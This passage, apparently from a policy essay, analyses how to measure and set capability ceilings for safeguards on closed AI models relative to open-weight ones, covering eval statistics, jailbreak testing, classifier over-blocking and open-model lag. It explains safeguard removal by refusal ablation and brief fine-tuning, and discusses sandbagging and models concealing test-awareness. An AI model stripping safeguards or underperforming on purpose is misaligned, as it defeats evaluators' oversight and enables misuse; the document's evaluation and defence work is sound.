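The results are not independent, however, because both models took the same tasks. If the laboratory happened to pick hard ones, both scores fall and the difference changes much less. A paired analysis uses this by taking the difference on each task before averaging. If the correlation between the two models' task scores is 0.7, the standard error becomes:

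√(4.8² + 4.8² − 2 × 0.7 × 4.8 × 4.8) = 3.7 points

The interval is now 14 ± 7.3 points, or about 7 to 21. Without pairing, the laboratory would have needed about 233 tasks to get an interval this narrow. Pairing doesn't require more tasks, but it does require each model's result on every task.

Repeating each task also makes scores more precise. In Miller's example, where scores are pass-or-fail and difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that once the comparison is paired, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two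 typical models had to differ by 11 points to rule out chance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

### When the interval is too narrow

These formulas treat the tasks as independent. Cyber tasks often come in groups, such as several flaws in one program, and a model that knows the program well may solve all of them. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the 70 tasks come from 14 programs, five from each, and the differences within a program have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens from 7–21 points to about 3–25.

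Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results that can illustrate this. In a test on about 830 entry points to open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. Wang gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of a paired difference with one attempt per question, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.7-point difference, so the two models are level. In a second test, starting from 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Even if each category counts as one observation, that difference is more than six standard errors. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, but anyone with the tasks could compare an open model in the same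 way.

The formulas leave out other sources of error, such as prompt wording and mistakes by an AI grader. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If the true standard error were twice the 3.7 points above, the interval would run from about −1 to 29. The paper's remedy includes a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model. If the test shows a clear difference, the pipeline's intervals are too narrow.

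### Choosing the best of many baselines

A laboratory that tests ten open models and takes the highest score as its baseline will probably overestimate the baseline. Suppose all ten have a true score of 48%. With the errors in the example, the highest score will on average be about 52%. The measured excess is then 10 points instead of the true 14, and the ceiling is four points too high.

Using the same tasks to choose the best open model and to measure it tends to overstate its ability, because the top score is partly luck. This bias is similar to the first-crosser bias in measurements of lag, and it gets worse as more open models come out. The laboratory can avoid it by choosing the model on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. Running the same tasks again removes only the luck in the model's answers, and the model may also have been lucky in which questions were included.

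Testing many domains can lead a developer to make the opposite mistake, restricting a domain because of a chance result. If a closed model has no excess in any of ten domains, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's procedure. With ten comparisons, the strongest result must be significant at a level of 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on.

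### Weighing the two mistakes

If the ceiling is too high, the safeguard lets excess capability through, and if it is too low, the safeguard blocks capability that anyone can get by downloading an open model. Where to set the ceiling within the interval depends on how harmful each mistake is relative to the other.

Let L be the cost of letting one point of excess through and B the cost of blocking one point of public capability. Withholding one more point saves L if the true excess is larger than the amount already withheld, and costs B if it is smaller. The developer should stop when the two balance, which happens at the amount w where:

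probability that the true excess is below w = L ÷ (L + B)

The table applies this rule to the example, assuming the error is normally distributed around 14 points. The ceiling is 62% minus the points withheld in the paired analysis.

| Cost of letting a point through, compared with blocking one | Points withheld, paired | Ceiling | Points withheld, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 11 | 51% | 8 |
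| Equal | 14 | 48% | 14 |
| 4 times | 17 | 45% | 20 |
| 19 times | 20 | 42% | 25 |
| 99 times | 23 | 39% | 30 |

A cautious developer withholds more when its measurements are noisier. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the developer withholds five points less with the paired analysis than with the unpaired one, at no added risk by its own standard. Better testing is therefore one of the easier ways to make a safeguard less annoying for users.

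Although nobody can measure L and B precisely, a developer that writes down a ratio has to defend it, which it could avoid by just calling its margin "conservative".

The rule also wrongly treats all points as equally valuable. A safeguard works by kind of task, so the developer should apply the same reasoning to each kind. If p is the probability that open models cannot do a given kind of task, withholding it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B. When the ratio of L to B is 4 to 1, this means withholding any kind of task with more than a 20% chance of being excess. At 99 to 1, the threshold is 1%.

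Estimating p takes more attempts than most evaluators make. An open model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a true success rate of up to about 45%. It would have to fail 29 times in a row to bring that limit below 10%.

### Why biology may need a wider margin than cyber

The worst outcome in biology is probably much worse than in cyber, and harder to undo, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread, while a software company can repair a flaw after an attack. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5 at launch because, it wrote, misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The alternative it considered was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

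The measurements in biology are also poorer, which widens the margin further. Suppose the developer uses a ratio of 4 to 1 and the paired error for cyber, and a ratio of 99 to 1 and the larger unpaired error for biology. If the measured excess is 14 points in both domains, the developer would withhold 17 points in cyber and 30 in biology.

But overblocking in biology slows medical research. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom. Anthropic expects AI's greatest benefits to come from biology and medicine. B is therefore large as well, which is a strong reason to vet researchers and give them separate access instead of lowering the margin for everyone.

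The ratio varies within a domain too. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The two tasks may require similar skill, but blocking the first hurts defenders much more.

A safeguard can have a wider margin without a weaker fallback model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has the same fallback models as Fable, and the one for biology is the stronger of the two. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic was more cautious in biology by having the classifier catch more requests. A full description of a margin should therefore give both the fallback model's level and the classifier's breadth.

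### Whether the model really falls to the ceiling

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber evaluations and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift beyond Opus 4.8. This is good evidence about people who submit attack tasks openly, but a competent attacker will disguise them, so testers need to disguise theirs too.

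Anthropic tests this internally with an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that imitates a human tester. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, sees which requests the safeguards block, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. A program checks whether the attacker has reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting a control server. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and said it had seen no successful bypass on more realistic ones.

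Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The institute's result is probably the better guide to what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do.

Some risk also remains when testers find no successful attack. If they make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker with an automated tool can make thousands of attempts.

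For an excess-only safeguard, testers should also measure what a successful attack yields. A bypass that yields only what an open model could provide has not breached the ceiling. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale to other companies that rates a jailbreak partly on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The scale also covers how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. But a severity score describes only one technique. To test the ceiling, an evaluator would give the best available attacker the same 70 tasks used to measure the excess, and compare the attacker's results through the protected model with the baseline's results.

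If the protected model then scores 51% and the baseline 48%, the difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the safeguard works, because a small test often misses real differences between models. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence bounds, fixed in advance, which require the evaluator to show that the two scores are close. The evaluator might decide that five points of leakage is tolerable, then pass the safeguard only if the whole interval lies within five points of the baseline. With the paired error in the example, this would take about 150 tasks even if the measured difference were exactly zero, so 70 tasks could never be enough.

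### FAR.AI's measure of what lies beneath

Most safeguards leave the underlying ability in place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to measure how much remains. Their software, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests an open-weight model, removes its safeguards, and tests it again. It estimates two quantities:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

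safety gap = capability after removal − capability before

The toolkit measures accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. The toolkit reads the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, so a refusal can't lower the score. It measures compliance by asking 1,111 openly harmful questions and having another AI model judge whether the tested model helped.

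The toolkit removes safeguards in two ways. The first is further training, for which 51 harmful requests with compliant answers were enough. The second, refusal ablation, needs no training. It takes the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a "refusal direction", then alters the weights so the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

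Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from usually below 5% to up to 95%. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, a model with 85% accuracy goes from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of 0.77, while a model with 55% accuracy has a gap of about 0.50. The safeguarded versions looked about equally safe at every size, so testing only those would have missed the larger models' greater ability. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

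The product is a rough measure because it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. A model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. Further training to remove refusals usually lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, whereas refusal ablation did little harm. An evaluator who uses only further training to remove a baseline model's refusals may therefore underestimate what that model can do.

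The baseline should use an open-weight model's stripped score. A closed developer can run the same comparison on its own model, with the safeguards off and on, but should aim for a gap equal to the excess. In the 70-task example, a perfect safeguard would lower the model's score from 62% to 48%. If the protected model scored 5%, the gap would be 57 points, and 43 of those would come from restricting ability that anyone could get by downloading an open model.

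### Keeping what the baseline can do

A fallback model can reach the right total by solving the wrong tasks, so testers should report separately how much permitted ability it loses and how much restricted ability it leaks. In the example of 100 planted flaws, the safeguard should let through 45 and withhold 25. Suppose the fallback model finds 38 of the 45 and 6 of the 25. Its total of 44 is only one below the target of 45, but it has lost 16% of the permitted findings and leaked 24% of the restricted ones.

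Outside tests at launch suggest that Fable 5 lost a great deal of capability to its classifiers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. A fallback still gives the user an answer, so the Vals AI figure shows how broad the classifiers were, not how often users got no answer.

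### How often classifiers stop legitimate users

Published rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier system with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But a session contains many exchanges, and a rate of 0.1% per exchange would affect about 5% of 50-exchange sessions. Both the refusal rate and the session rate also include requests that the classifiers were right to stop.

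Even a very low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 500 harmless requests, or about five for every harmful one it blocks.

Averages also hide which users are blocked most. If biologists send 0.1% of all requests and the classifier blocks half of them, those blocks are only 0.05% of all requests. The block rate among people who work in the restricted field is more useful. Early reports from security researchers were negative. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cyber, including reading a blog post, and another researcher found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

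Anthropic has since improved on this, but its headline figures are relative and don't give the underlying rates. It cut biology fallbacks by 85% in August, then reported 60% fewer false positives in cyber with Fable 5.1. Part of the cyber improvement came from changing the rules to let the model look for flaws, not only from a more accurate classifier. In September, Anthropic's help page listed its false-positive rates as lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, which leaves cyber with the highest of the four.

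To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model judge which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Sampling from older models was sensible because people whom Fable kept blocking may have stopped sending it such work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of one company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

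Testing an excess-only safeguard also requires measuring how often it blocks requests that the best open model could have fulfilled, and none of these figures includes that rate. Evaluators could estimate it by running a sample of blocked requests on that open model and checking the answers.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All of these measurements depend on the model trying its best in tests. If it deliberately does worse, which is called sandbagging, the error is systematic, so adding tasks narrows the interval around the wrong number without correcting it. In the example, a closed model that holds back seven points scores 55%, which cuts the measured excess from 14 points to seven. As with weak elicitation, the developer would then withhold too little, or too much if the open model held back.

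Sandbagging could also make a useless safeguard look effective. Testers look for a drop in the protected model's score to the ceiling, and a model that fails on purpose produces the same drop. If it then performs at full ability for a real attacker, the safeguard won't hold it to the ceiling.

Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging by taking random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, 500 from biology and chemistry and 300 from cyber. A grader model scored each transcript for signs that Mythos 5.1 had deliberately underperformed or considered doing so. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One scored higher for strange behaviour, but it had degenerated into gibberish. For the biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic used a version of the model trained without refusals, so that ordinary refusals would not look like inability.

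Anthropic calls this audit "lightweight", and it could miss a model that hides its reasoning. In the same system card, Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In a separate study of an early version, investigators used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language, and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test but never mentioned this. Anthropic did not consider these cases signs of serious misalignment, but they show why reading transcripts isn't enough.

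The translation tool would be more useful here if evaluators applied it to the dangerous tasks a model failed and looked for signs that it knew the answers. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. A model that lacks a skill should improve slowly, while one that is hiding it may jump to a high score after a few examples. A little training can also raise a model's score by teaching it the format of the test, so a jump isn't proof of hiding. Evaluators should therefore give the baseline model the same training and see whether its score jumps too.

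## Keeping the ceiling current as open models improve

A correct, well-tested ceiling can be out of date within weeks, because the next open-weight release may be able to do some of what the safeguard withholds. Most estimates from the past year put open models three to four months behind closed ones in general ability, but the lag on any particular day can be much longer or shorter.

### How far behind open models have been

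Epoch AI has published two averages based on its general index. Mozilla's recurring report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives its own figure, based on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Raschka counts days on an Artificial Analysis index.

| Estimate | Period covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
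| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Data up to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI's more exact figure for the earlier period was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure. Epoch AI also changed its method. It averaged the lag over levels of ability for the first estimate, but for the second it compared the best open model available on each day with the closed models that came before it. The average gap barely changed, from 7 to 8 index points.

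The estimates also use different rules for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI accepts a statistical tie, so its first study counted DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4 although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Raschka requires an equal or higher score. Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to Epoch AI's six-month estimate under its stricter rule than to its headline estimate of four months.

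Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Its estimate of open models' lag agrees with Epoch AI's, though, so that number shows little sign of bias. Mozilla also reports that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on another Artificial Analysis index. That gap includes the effect of the closed models' fallbacks, so a developer that relied on it could make open models look closer just by tightening its own safeguard.

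The choice of tests can matter more than any of this. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in the summer. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored Kimi K3 higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of agent benchmarks, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

### Why one model has two lags

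Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score was Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Raschka put the same open model 93 days behind. Neither model had got better or worse in the meantime, but 29 days had passed:

lag today = lag at release + days since release

Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. The 93 days are the time that had passed since a closed model first offered the performance of the best publicly downloadable model. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore state which of these they mean and the date.

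A growing lag alone is not a reason to move the ceiling. Kimi K3.1 Pro was as capable in December as in November, so a ceiling that matched it on 4 November was still right on 3 December, unless another open model had overtaken it in the relevant domain. But the excess had grown, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a safeguard on it has to withhold more above the same ceiling.

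A prominent open release may not change the ceiling either. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, making it the leading American open-weight model with a score of 323. That was 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people could already download. Ergo would affect a ceiling only if it were better at some dangerous task than its general score suggests.

### The gap grows, then drops

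The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model is released, and then it drops at once. Suppose Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the planned date of 27 July, and no other open model beat its score on Raschka's index before November. In that case, the lag rose from 95 days on 27 July to 194 days on 3 November, then fell to 64 days on 4 November, when a better open model was released. Over the 100 days from 27 July to 3 November, the lag averaged about 145 days, well above its value at either release.

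The gap has sometimes closed completely. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. That comparison is between countries, but many of the leading open-weight models have been Chinese.

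Cloutier and colleagues attribute these steps to how new methods spread. A closed laboratory finds a better way to train models and jumps ahead, and other developers work out what it did and copy it. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months to close the gap. In the current period, dominated by agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

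Cloutier and colleagues' figures show the catch-up time falling by between 29% and 44% with each generation, less than the halving they describe, and they chose the benchmarks for each period partly by taste. The faster pace of closed releases is easier to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current period, so by the time an open model matches one of these models, two or three more have usually come out.

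Under the same assumptions about Kimi K3, replacing repeated testing with a rule that lets through whatever closed models could do four months earlier would have set the ceiling too high one day and too low the next. On 3 November, the rule would have let through everything closed models could do in early July, including Fable 5's abilities, although the best open model had only matched a closed model from April. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from September, so the rule would have withheld about two months of progress already available in a model anyone could download.

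### When closed models jump ahead

A lag measures how long ago closed models reached the best open model's current level, so it does not register a sudden jump by a closed model. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and the best open model is four points behind, so the lag is four months. A closed developer then releases a model seven points above its previous best. The lag the next day is still four months, because closed models passed the open model's level four months ago. But at one point a month, open models would need 11 months to reach the new closed model.

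Open models may catch up with a jump sooner if their developers can copy the method behind it. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview's jump in exploit development within five months, though open models stayed well behind in long attacks. The same jump can therefore give a model a short lead in one kind of work and a long lead in another.

Trend lines are no better at predicting when the gap will close. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one Artificial Analysis index and extended it until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, and showed why by repeating the exercise on 18 benchmarks. The average lag was flat at just under five months. Open models had almost caught up in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but the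 lag had grown on most of the other benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

Mozilla's figures could lead to the same mistake. They show the length of task that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. A single jump like Mythos Preview's would make that date wrong.

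Comparing only released models misses part of the gap, because laboratories may have stronger models that they have trained but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and so may start measuring the gap for a new level of ability months after a laboratory first reached it.

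Unreleased models don't affect today's ceiling, which depends on what open models can do, but they matter for planning. When a laboratory releases a model it has been holding back, the excess grows immediately, even if nobody has made progress that month. The laboratory knows the release is coming and can prepare the tests in advance, but outsiders who rely on the published lag cannot.

### Review dates, triggers and expiry

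Suppose that on 1 January a developer's closed model solves 62% of the test tasks and the best open model solves 48%, so the developer sets the safeguard's ceiling at 48%. On 1 March, another company publishes the weights of a model that solves 55%. If the developer does not review the ceiling until 1 July, the safeguard will block, for four months, seven percentage points of performance that anyone can get by downloading the new model.

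The table shows how long this would last under different rules. It assumes that the developer sets the new ceiling correctly each time.

| Rule | Ceiling rises | Days spent blocking public ability |
|---|---|---|
| Review every six months | 1 July | 122 |
| Review every three months | 1 April | 31 |
| Test after each major open release, taking three weeks | 22 March | 21 |
| Restriction expires after 90 days unless renewed | 1 April | 31 |

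Fixed review dates let the developer book testers and computing time in advance. But an open release can come at any point between reviews, so the average delay is half the interval. For half-yearly reviews that is three months, nearly as long as the average lag. The four open-weight models that mattered most in the second half of 2026 (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) came out about seven weeks apart on average. A developer that reviewed its ceiling in early June and early December would not have accounted for any of them until December.

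A trigger reduces the delay if the developer decides beforehand what sets it off. "Each major release" is too vague, since Ergo was a major release but didn't change the general baseline. A better rule would be to run a short test in the relevant domain on every open-weight model from a leading developer, and a full test on any that comes within a few points of the baseline. This still misses gradual improvement. Somebody may publish a better scaffold for an old model, or a version with further training, and either is likely to get less attention than a new model. A developer that uses triggers should therefore also keep a quarterly review.

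Without automatic expiry, an overdue review leaves the restriction in place, and the delay hurts the users it blocks. With automatic expiry, the restriction ends unless the developer renews it with a new measurement, so the developer has a strong reason to test on time. In the example, the developer tests, finds the new open model at 55% and renews the safeguard at that level. If the test isn't ready by 1 April, the public gets the closed model's full 62%, seven points above the best open model.

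That kind of failure is bad where misuse could be catastrophic, and it would be worst in biology, where nobody can yet measure the excess well. Setting an expiry date would also mean guessing how long open models will take to catch up next time. A four-month limit on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, counted from April, would have run out in August. That would have been about right for exploit development, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, but much too early for long attacks.

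Letting a restriction expire makes more sense for tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as explaining a known flaw. For dangerous tasks, the restriction could stay in place after the deadline, but the developer would have to publish its reasons for keeping it without a new test. Combined with a trigger and a quarterly review, this would prevent most of the delay without accidentally removing a safeguard.

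Anthropic's cyber fallback gives an idea of how long a delay can last. By early December, Claude Opus 4.8 had been behind the open frontier in building exploits for more than three months, since GLM-5.3 became available to download. Anthropic has never promised to follow the open frontier for exploit requests, but a developer that had would be well overdue.

### Raising the ceiling on an inflated score

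The quickest rule would raise the ceiling as soon as an open developer announces a score. Suppose the company that publishes its model on 1 March claims 58%, and the closed developer raises its ceiling from 48% to 58% the same day. On 1 April, an independent laboratory finds that the open model actually solves 50%. For 31 days, the safeguard has allowed eight percentage points of ability that attackers could not have got from any open model.

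One way to compare this with the late review is to multiply the size of each error by its duration. The late review blocked seven points for 122 days, or 854 point-days. The early increase let through eight points for 31 days, or 248 point-days. If letting a point through does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as blocking one for the same time, the early increase was the worse mistake. It is also harder to reverse, because an attacker who wrote an exploit in March still has it after the developer lowers the ceiling again.

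A closed developer that relied on DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro instead of CAISI's would have overestimated open models' progress by about six months.

An accurate announcement can also mislead if it covers only part of a domain. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's CyberGym score, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that the model scored lower than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Lifting every cyber restriction because of the CyberGym score would have allowed access to a good deal of capability that open models still lacked.

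The announcement of a new open model should therefore only start the testing, and the ceiling can then rise in stages. If the first week of tests on the downloaded weights shows that the model can reliably do one kind of task, the developer can allow that kind while testing the rest.

### Whose measurements could start a review

A developer should not be the only judge of when open models have caught up, because it has commercial reasons to loosen its safeguards and sometimes political reasons to keep them. Several outside organisations publish measurements that could trigger an update to the ceiling.

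CAISI is the best source on cyber capabilities. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. It also compares developers' claims with its own results, as it did for GLM-5.2, which makes inflated scores easy to spot. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before people could download it. But these reports cover only one or two models at a time, and a developer of closed models can't count on having a report for every open release.

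Epoch AI keeps a dated list of its work on open models, which includes the general lags and a cyber comparison from 16 October. That comparison came 49 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it would have been a slow trigger but a useful check on CAISI's result. Epoch AI's two general averages are seven months apart, which is too far for a developer to use either to decide when to act. The underlying index is more useful because Epoch AI adds scores for individual models.

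Mozilla published editions of its report in July and September, but they rely largely on other organisations' benchmarks, so the report adds little as a trigger. Artificial Analysis tests new models quickly, but its general scores are useful only for choosing which models to test for dangerous abilities. In biology, SecureBio's dashboard is the closest equivalent to the cyber measurements.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the developer to run its own short test within days of an open model's release, and to commit to a full review if that test or an outside report shows that an open model has passed the baseline. Otherwise, the developer could avoid raising its ceiling by not testing.

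### What defenders gain from the lag

While a closed model is ahead, its developer can give it to defenders before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A similarly capable open model followed about five months after the project began.

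Finding a flaw protects nobody until users have installed the repair, so the useful part of the lead is shorter than the lag:

time to spare = lag − time to find the flaw − time to repair it − time for users to install the repair

If open models lag by five months, a team that needs two months to find a flaw, one to fix it and one to get the update to users has a month to spare. But if users take three months to install the update, many will still be exposed when attackers get an equivalent model.

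Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw is. For example, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes to build exploits that needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who use their lead to find thousands of flaws therefore also need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

Five months were also not enough to find every flaw. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media. The Glasswing partners may already have reported some of these, but so many findings suggest that many old flaws were left for anyone using the next capable model to find.

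Defenders get this lead only if the developer gives the full model to enough vetted defenders during the lag, because a safeguard on the public model blocks them along with everybody else. The lead in a particular skill ends when somebody publishes weights that match it, wherever the closed developer has set its ceiling. Keeping the ceiling low after that gives defenders no extra time to repair their software and leaves them with a weaker tool than the one attackers can download.

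## When a relative standard is not enough

An excess-only safeguard limits how far a closed model can exceed the best open models, but not how dangerous the open models become. A developer can therefore measure the open frontier correctly, update its ceiling on time and still offer the public a dangerous ability. In some cases, a developer or regulator also has to ask how much harm an ability could do, even if others already provide it.

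### How small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. Suppose a rule allows a company to publish a model's weights if the release makes a serious attack no more than 10% more likely than before. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 came out about seven weeks apart, or roughly seven a year. If each release raised the risk by the full 10%, the risk would nearly double in a year (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) and almost quadruple in two, even though every company followed the rule.

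*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open release against the previous one, and warns that total risk could grow exponentially. In the example, the total grows exponentially because the allowance is a percentage of it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in those from shark attacks. An absolute allowance of, say, one extra serious attack per decade would make the growth linear, but the total would still have no upper limit.

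The growth is also hard to see because companies use different baselines. If one company reports an increase over its own last model and another reports one over a rival's, nobody can add the two figures together. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could then rise undetected.

They also point to a similar rule in European transport regulation, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule works for railways because existing trains have a known accident record, and each safer train tightens the standard for the next. With AI models, however, each more capable open release loosens the standard.

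### When one company sets the standard for everyone

A relative standard lets the least cautious company decide for the rest when they can stop restricting a dangerous task. Suppose ten companies have models that can do the task, and nine keep the weights private. Once the tenth publishes its weights, the other nine can stop withholding the task on their own services and truthfully report that they have no excess.

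*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version of a relative standard, in which companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Counting only weights that people can already download avoids this problem, but it doesn't help once somebody has published a model's weights.

A developer of closed models has to accept the open frontier as it is. A regulator can influence the frontier somewhat by setting conditions for publishing weights in its own country, though it can't recall copies or stop a company abroad from publishing. A regulator that applied a relative standard to closed services but had no policy on open releases would leave the most important decision to whichever company published next.

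### Harms that add up and harms that replace each other

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay that rejects this way of reasoning, compares AI companies to laboratories that experiment with making pathogens more dangerous. In its example, one lab's security is so poor that the lab has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. The essay argues that marginal risk is an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because others are building them too.

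However, the tenth such laboratory is still unacceptable when its marginal risk is calculated correctly. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic in a month, the chance of at least one pandemic that month is 9.6%. The tenth laboratory adds about 0.9 percentage points of that, almost as much as if it were the only one.

A safeguard that restricts only the excess can work for deliberate misuse because the misuser could have used an open model instead. A criminal who breaks into a company with a closed model rather than an open one still commits only one break-in, so the closed model may add no harm. The safeguard doesn't suit accidents, such as a model damaging a system during ordinary work, because every additional model in use brings its own chance of an accident. A developer can't justify weak protection against accidents by showing that an open model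 is equally accident-prone.

### Whether a download really replaces the service

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare) that nobody can keep dangerous models from malicious users for long. Uren expects that anyone will be able to run a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Strict safeguards on closed models would then achieve little, in Uren's view, and governments should concentrate on securing public and private computer systems.

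How much a safeguard achieves depends on what blocked attackers do next. Ignoring attackers who get past it, a simple estimate is:

attacks prevented = A × (c − s × o)

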